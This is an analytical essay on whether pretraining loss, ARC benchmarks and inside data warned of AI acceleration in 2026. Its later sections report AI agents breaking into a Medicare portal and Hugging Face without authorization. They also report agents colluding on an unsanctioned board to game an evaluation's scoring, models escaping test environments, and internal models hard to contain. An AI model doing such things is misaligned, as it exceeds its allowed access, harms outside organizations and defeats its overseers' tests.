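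Pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. For a text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the loss is about 1.4. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. The perplexity in this example is about 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on the whole, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

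The test text must not be in the training data, or the model could do well from memory, so OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation with OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling this codebase the best held-out test they have, and mentions a staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss." (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.) Using unpublished code keeps the test text out of the training data about as well as ARC Prize's private puzzles do. But the test isn't a novelty benchmark, because predicting code is the task the model has trained on most, even though this particular code is new to it.

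In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for taking the number seriously because most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. For example, the last line of a long function is easier to predict after working out what the function does. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a program can give short codes to the tokens that the predictor rates as likely.

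Loss has some advantages over a benchmark as a warning signal. It doesn't get stuck at zero when a model is weak, and it falls a little with every improvement in prediction. Developers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions or use tools. OpenAI staff said in *GPT 4.5* that they could predict it in advance, so a company could have some idea of how good a model's pretraining will be before paying for the full training run. A novelty benchmark can't do that because it needs a finished system to test.

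There is also evidence that loss falls before ability improves. In the small models described earlier, scores on MMLU began to rise only after loss had fallen below a certain level. But loss can give advance warning only if that level is known beforehand. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. Loss is also an average, so it doesn't show which abilities have improved. Common strings account for most of it, so a model could become much better at something rare and dangerous with almost no change in its loss.

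### OpenAI's 13 models

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. He wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Two days later, in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year before the break and 14% after it. The ratio is rough because the fit estimates two slopes and a date from 13 points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary of METR's work, gives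 a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Outsiders learned of the break on November 22, about nine months after it happened. The delay was between 267 and 294 days, depending on when in February the break came.

OpenAI had the information for longer than that. METR dated each model by its release, but OpenAI could measure a model's loss as soon as pretraining ended, before later training, testing and launch preparation. If those steps took a plausible three months, OpenAI's staff had their first unusually low readings by about November 2025, a year before the public did.

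Dating models by release can also distort the slope. Suppose a company finishes pretraining new models at even intervals over 12 months, and meanwhile cuts the wait before release from six months to three. The releases then span nine months, so loss appears to fall a third faster than it did. A distortion of that size would matter in a close case, but it can't produce a sevenfold change.

The break is dated to February because of the losses of later models, and probably no one would have recognized it that month, even with every figure available. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Losses began to improve with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Someone watching for a clear new record would have seen none until after April.

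### A breakthrough or a backlog

Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by less than the one before, so if computing power grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly. For loss to fall faster, something must have changed at OpenAI, such as how fast it was adding computing power or how good its training methods were.

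The change in February 2026 may have happened because AI has begun to speed up the research. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But that forecast doesn't establish what caused the February change.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw thinks the break mostly reflects a backlog. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as people who follow the industry already knew. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had unused computing power and five or six months, which was enough time for another, larger training run, since outside estimates put the biggest runs at three to four months. gw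 doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The numbers are compatible with this. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted lines fall by about 0.07 and 0.12, or 0.19 in total. A steady decline of just under 0.05 a year would have ended in the same place. If gw is right, that rate is closer to OpenAI's underlying pace than either fitted slope, and the curve should flatten once the company has used up its backlog. If AI-driven research caused the break, the fall should continue or get steeper. OpenAI's chart includes one unreleased model, which METR left out of its fit. That model's loss is even lower than GPT-6.2's, so the flattening had not obviously begun by November.

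Anthropic's data provide a partial check on OpenAI's. After Anthropic published a loss curve in December, METR added that the company's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That flat period would explain why the change in OpenAI's curve looks so sharp, but not why Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster.

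The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer cuts a file into 270 tokens instead of 300, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss per token one ninth higher. An uncorrected change like this would hide progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat part of the curve too flat. It wouldn't create a fall two years later unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

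Two years' worth of improvement in a few months is a capability jump whether the cause is a backlog or AI improving itself. A backlog is less alarming, but for someone who wanted warning, the cause matters mainly for predicting what comes next.

### What loss missed in 2024

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a company rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as an assistant should.

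oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces figures from Kaplan's reply. The AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss of o3 was only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, which is about a month's progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026. Its index score was 22 points higher, more than a year's progress at the pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024. Claude models followed the same pattern. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Companies measure loss on their own code, so one can compare the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their levels.)

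Anyone relying on loss would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, because o1's loss was the same as GPT-4o's to three decimal places. ARC-AGI-1 and mathematics tests both registered the change, so detecting it required some test of the finished model, though not necessarily a novelty benchmark. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and used more computation per question. None of these changes affects how well the underlying model predicts unseen code.

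Loss could even have been misleading. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models in the table but was less capable than o1 by Anthropic's index. It did score ten points more than GPT-4o, so better prediction apparently improved capability somewhat. Loss seems to measure one of two inputs to capability, and most of the progress in 2024 came from the other.

Kaplan also warns that a company can change its loss through how it arranges training or formats the test. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a company trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, making the loss on that token, and therefore the average loss, infinite. An auditor would spot this at once, but there are probably subtler versions.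 Companies have little reason to make their models look worse while loss is just a published statistic, but they would have more reason if limits on development depended on it.

Outsiders have often used training compute as a substitute for data of this kind, since they can estimate a company's computing power from its chips and data centers. Kaplan's post casts doubt on that too. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, that public estimates have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have accounted for most recent progress. If a company can get ahead without a very large training run, observers who rely on spending on such a run as an early sign will miss the advance.

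### No matching break in the indexes

If OpenAI's models were learning to predict so much better in 2026, their scores on other tests should have risen faster too. METR found no trend break at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index, the MCI, which is part of the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score on Epoch AI's index was ten points higher. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.09 between February and September 2026, so at the same ratio its models should have gained about 32 points in those seven months. GPT-6 Astra scored only 19 points above GPT-5, which had come out 13 months before it. This calculation is rough because the ratio comes from one pair of models, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by rounding.

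On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how much their answers improve when they write out more reasoning. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two inputs in different proportions over time.

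On this hypothesis, an index can rise in a straight line while the source of progress changes. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning, while pretraining barely improved. In 2026, pretraining became the main source of progress. The total kept rising at a similar rate, and neither an index nor a loss curve would have been enough to show the change. The hypothesis also suggests that the index should bend upwards if pretraining and the use of long reasoning both improve quickly at the same time.

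More mundane explanations are also possible. Ho and colleagues detected simulated accelerations within two or three months, but real data are noisier, so a break could be present in the indexes and still be too recent to detect. Alternatively, OpenAI's code may have become easier for its models to predict for reasons largely unrelated to general ability.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic was closer to an inspection than loss curves are, since those are numbers a company chooses to release. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic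 gave it free use of its models.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was more cautious, judging that the rate had *likely* doubled from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks.

The main evidence was the AECI, from which METR calculated its 1.9-fold acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

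After the report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a third reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. On this reading, the acceleration that analysts found in 2024 was specific to OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. Both breaks may reflect the same event, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year or more later. Progress in the industry's best models has accelerated only once, whereas one might expect a second acceleration if AI coding agents had caused one.

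This is a strong objection to treating October 2025 as the start of AI-driven research, and it would account for the weaker result with all developers included. It does less to explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster in 2026, because reinforcement learning hardly affects loss. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. For the current acceleration, it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80%, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

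Another dispute is over whether the slope changed at all, or whether there was only a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. With a jump allowed for when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, the slope afterwards is still 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay agrees with METR that there was more than a jump, but thinks the acceleration was nearer 1.5-fold for much of 2026. The distinction matters for forecasts because the index gains about 29 points a year at METR's faster rate, whereas after a pure jump it would return to its earlier rate of about 15.

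### The evidence nobody else can check

Readers can't settle these arguments because they can't see most of the relevant data. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely state its broad conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it added a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

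At least some of the people best placed to explain the acceleration did not think AI was the main cause. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher, identified as L, whose favored explanation appears in the published text only as a "redacted non-AI factor." Two of the 11 researchers that METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

Publishing all the evidence might not have ended the disagreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The redactions are therefore somewhat less damaging than they sound, but even people who had seen nearly all the evidence could not say with confidence whether AI research had doubled in speed.

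The public version of a report that Anthropic published in August stated an uncertain estimate more firmly than the private version did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

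Both phrasings are accurate, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15.

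### Three measures for the public

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that AI companies could publish regularly. They cover the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well a company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of each from its own operations and said it would let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor them.

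AI's share of the research is the most promising of these measurements as a warning, because it could rise before the resulting models exist. But the speed-up is not proportional to the share. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, research is at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. If the share rises steadily, the speed-up may be hardly noticeable for a long time and then increase very quickly, so it is most important to measure the last few percentage points carefully. They are also the hardest to measure, because the remaining work is likely to be difficult to define or check.

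Compute allocation changes earlier still, since a company has to assign computers to a project before it gets results. But it measures effort, which can fail. If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining efforts stalled for two years. Token use has the same limitation. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile were using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. The increase could mean that AI had become twice as useful or that tokens had become easier to waste.

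The oversight measure would help to show whether a company could still notice and stop a problem after a warning, but it doesn't track capability. A single reading of any of the three measures can't reveal a break in trend, so their value depends on whether Anthropic keeps publishing them and defines them the same way each time.

### Whether the inside data came first

The table sets the inside measurements beside what the ARC tests registered.

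| Change | Start, according to inside data | Data public | ARC scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Not visible in loss | November 22, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1: 18% in September 2024, 75.7% that December |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | November 5, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2: only slightly faster after November 2025. ARC-AGI-3: above 5% on July 9, 2026 |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 22, 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: above 5% on July 9, 2026 |

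In two of three cases, the companies' internal data showed a change before the benchmark did. OpenAI's loss departed from its trend more than four months before any model passed 5% on ARC-AGI-3, or earlier if one counts from the end of pretraining. Anthropic's index began to climb faster about nine months before any model passed 5%. People outside the companies saw the benchmark result first, 119 days before METR published its assessment and 136 days before OpenAI published its losses.

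Part of the companies' lead is visible only in hindsight, because confirming a break takes several later models. In August, Anthropic still described its speed-up as somewhat under twofold, even with all its own data. The internal measurements and the ARC scores may also reflect different changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced the largest single rise on ARC-AGI-3 before September, but Anthropic's loss curve has the less distinct break.

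The public got this information late mostly because OpenAI chose not to publish it, at least for loss. If OpenAI had published each model's loss on release day, the first clear record would have come after GPT-5.5 in April. Assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol lay on METR's fitted line, its loss in July was about 0.03 below GPT-5.5's, a bigger drop than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Readers would then have had the loss and the ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% at about the same time, and each would have made the other harder to dismiss. They would have had the loss weeks or months before the score only if OpenAI had published it when pretraining ended, before the model's release.

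## What outsiders learned about unreleased models, and when

Outsiders have to wait for benchmark scores as well as for internal data. ARC Prize can run its hidden games only on a model it can reach through the developer's servers, and the developer decides when to grant access. The best public score can therefore stay flat while the developer's staff are already using a stronger model to write code and run experiments.

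Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Even METR, which Anthropic let in, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

### Two arguments from 2025

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that many companies' safety policies focused on testing models before releasing them to the public. An AI model can do damage before it is released, so this approach suits it less well than it suits cars or toys, which don't endanger customers until they are sold.

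Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* the same year. Apollo argued that skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so the company gains a great deal by using its newest model to do their work, and can do this out of sight of regulators and competitors. It expected the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them.

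Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about how much of their research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues mention competition and fear of regulation or a damaged reputation. They think outsiders who estimate the level of automation from indirect signals will get far less reliable answers than companies would get from their own monitoring. A score on unfamiliar games is a very indirect signal of automation.

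### From internal use to release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic has disclosed that internal use began on February 24, 2026, 42 days before it published the system card on April 7.

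Even then, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The general public got a Mythos-class model on June 9, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, as two configurations of one new model. General release therefore came 105 days after the first internal use of a Mythos model, although the model released in June was newer than the one staff had in February.

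When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 29 days. The model might have scored near zero, as the leading public models did, but outsiders had no way to find out.

A rough calculation shows how much progress outsiders could miss during a wait of this length. If unreleased models improved at the same pace as the official ARC-AGI-3 scores, about 1.15 log-odds units a month, their scores would have compared with the public ones as follows.

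| Best public score | Score inside, if 42 days ahead | Score inside, if 105 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (June 1) | 7% | 45% |
| 30.2% (July 24) | 68% | 96% |

With the best available harness, near-perfect scores came only 56 days after the first public score above 5%. If the companies were 105 days ahead, their unreleased models could have mastered the games before any public score passed 5%.

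A model can start affecting AI research as soon as staff have it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each employee contributes and marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, which it says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident about the model's effect on research than it had been for any earlier model.

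### Models that may never come out

Outsiders may never get to test a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in a risk report on August 14. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

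*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than its successor Mythos 5, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Outside testers with full access to Model 2 would have had the same difficulty if they had used those tests.

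The risk report covered events only up to July 15, so it was already a month out of date when it appeared. It also disclosed a much older problem, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For 11 months, ending in April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A model can therefore have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it, and in this case the public learned of the difference more than three months after it ended.

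On November 24, Axios published the broadest claim about unreleased models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

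An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, disputed that the internal models were much stronger.

The report is hard to dismiss because it has so many sources, but it gives no scores or dates, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, the report is a reason to treat public scores as a lower limit on what AI can do.

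OpenAI's reply also points to a conflict between two safety goals. If a company releases its models more slowly, the public has more time to prepare for each one after hearing about it. But if outside testers get access only at release, slower releases make public scores fall further behind the company's unreleased models. A company can avoid this by giving testers access before release.

### Incidents and disclosures by date

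The table compares five events with the best public ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness.

| Event | Date (2026) | When outsiders learned of it | Model | Best score at the event | Best score at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview | February 24 | March 26 (leak); April 7 (system card) | Claude Mythos Preview | Test not yet launched | 0.37% |
| An agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 (government); September 24 (public) | Unnamed OpenAI research model | 1.5% | 62.7% |
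| Agents break into Hugging Face | July | Summer (OpenAI); August (METR's report) | Unreleased OpenAI models | 1.5% to 30.2%, depending on the day | 30.2% in August |
| Anthropic's staff use Model 2 | By July 15 | August 14 | Model 2 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in cryptography | Withheld | December 2 (US government); December 5 (companies) | Unnamed, unreleased | Unknown | 81.2% |

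The Medicare breach came 77 days before GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on September 3, and the attack on Hugging Face came at least 34 days before it. When the Medicare breach happened, no model had an official score above 1.5%.

The severity of these effects is debatable. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In both cases, an AI system broke into another organization's computers without being asked to, which a warning system should anticipate. An analyst who counts only large-scale harm would still leave out the Medicare case.

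### Why Australia heard so late

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) traces the several causes of the Medicare delay day by day. The agent found that it could use a public reporting page to make a government server run its instructions, without an account or password. OpenAI noticed only in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and evaluation activity.

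On September 10, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read it the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The breach became public on September 24. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

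The public announcement came 98 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the breach and another 26 to tell the Australian government, and the public heard 14 days after that. Stricter disclosure rules could have shortened only the roughly 40 days after OpenAI noticed, which were less than half of the delay. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better to notice the breach sooner.

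### When the test itself causes harm

In its August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's models had also broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The two companies announced their incidents about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

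Testing is meant to let a company see a worrying result and act before anyone gets hurt, but here the harm began during the test, which left no time to act. If companies respond by testing less, they will be less likely to discover a dangerous ability early. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that testing before release was becoming less reliable because models more often recognized tests and exploited loopholes in them.

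ARC-AGI-3 might not have helped even with access to the unreleased models, because its games don't test hacking. Anthropic gave a better warning on April 7, 72 days before the Medicare breach, when its system card for Mythos Preview described the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Mythos Preview was another company's model, but this was the kind of ability that mattered.

### The cryptography findings

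The warning about the weaknesses in cryptography may have come in time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months." The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

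Both companies had planned to move to the newer standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. If no attacker exploits the weaknesses before then, the companies will have had enough time to protect themselves. Other organizations learned later and may take longer to switch.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the public received the news in confusing pieces. In late November, there were rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, with the backing of eight large technology companies. The same day, US agencies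 said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity stocks soared, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, since publishing them could help attackers, but they also withheld the dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the discoveries came before or after Astra's September score, or use them to judge whether ARC-AGI-3 worked as an early warning. Even if the score came first, it didn't indicate that cryptography was at risk.

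### Companies also advertise

Companies have strong reasons to reveal some of what their unreleased models can do. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A company in that position gains from showing off an unreleased model, and sometimes also from admitting that the model is dangerous.

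OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that secrecy does not always delay a warning. By August 14, 20 days before ARC Prize published Astra's score, Axios had reported that OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as the kind of action OpenAI had always promised if capabilities outstripped safety. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber capabilities. People who followed the news therefore learned what kind of danger to prepare for before the benchmark result came out.

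Outsiders have also learned about unreleased models from mathematical results. Mills reports that the version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research model, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on December 4. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

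A proof of a famous conjecture is unusually trustworthy evidence about an unreleased model, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. Harness settings and leaked test problems also matter much less, since nobody had a solution to leak. Such a proof also shows differences between models that don't appear on a saturated benchmark. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the better harness, so no score on that benchmark could have shown that an internal model was stronger.

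A proof shows only that a model succeeded at least once. A company can try a thousand conjectures and announce the three it solves, whereas a benchmark has a fixed number of problems and its score includes the failures. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power or human help a proof took, or how long the company had it before publishing. A proof gives no advance warning of AI's effect on mathematics because it is already an example of that effect. It may give warning of effects in other fields that rely on similar reasoning, such as cryptography, but outsiders can't tell from it which field will be next or when.

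### Leaks, resignations and rivals

Outsiders also learn about unreleased models from leaks. According to Miraflow, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 3,000 internal files on March 26, including a draft announcement that called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed." The leak came 12 days before the official announcement and reduced the public's wait from 42 days to 30. Miraflow also says the leak forced Anthropic to announce the model formally, so without it the wait might have been longer than 42 days. Outsiders can't count on leaks, though, and a company that improves its security will have fewer of them.

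Resignations are public, but they contain little technical information. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Fortune's (2026) coverage of his resignation included the remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If true, this matters because senior staff are likely to know more about internal models. But a person may resign months after seeing something alarming, or because of a disagreement about policy, and confidentiality may prevent them from giving details. Coxon's warning came after Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, so it did not give earlier notice than the benchmark.

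Competition is a more dependable check on secrecy because it limits how long one company can hide a jump, but it works much less well if both leading companies hold back their models. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that an ability in one leading laboratory may soon appear in another. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.6 Sol to itself in July, Claude Opus 5 would still have crossed a 5% alarm threshold on ARC-AGI-3 15 days later. If Anthropic had held back its models too, the alarm might not have come until xAI's Grok 4.7, 74 days after Sol. According to Mills, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

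## What safety plans and laws do with a warning

If the best score on a novelty benchmark jumped from 2% to 60% tomorrow, neither the leading companies' main safety frameworks nor the main laws on advanced AI in the United States and Europe would require those companies to respond. The frameworks cover dangerous abilities in particular fields, and the laws mostly require companies to write plans, follow them and report certain harms.

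### What triggers a safeguard

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, developers use safety frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. To test for this capability, a developer can have novices simulate the key steps of an attack with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

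| | Anthropic (version 3.3, May 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, resisting human control | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement |
| How often | Risk reports every three to six months, with updates on individual models in between | "Regularly," with no fixed interval | Before any deployment that might reach a new threshold |
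| Internal use | Review before staff use a model widely | Large-scale internal use, once a model passes the AI research threshold | Internal agents that greatly advance capability; safeguards during development at the "critical" level |

None of these versions lists ARC-AGI or any other novelty benchmark as a trigger. That is reasonable for safeguards, because a high score on unfamiliar games doesn't show whether a company needs better filters against weapons questions or better defenses against hackers. But a large rise in the score could sensibly trigger an extra round of tests for dangerous abilities. Many false alarms would be acceptable, because each would lead only to extra testing. If 21% of alarms were real, as in the earlier example of statistical detection, a company would run about five rounds of tests for each real acceleration.

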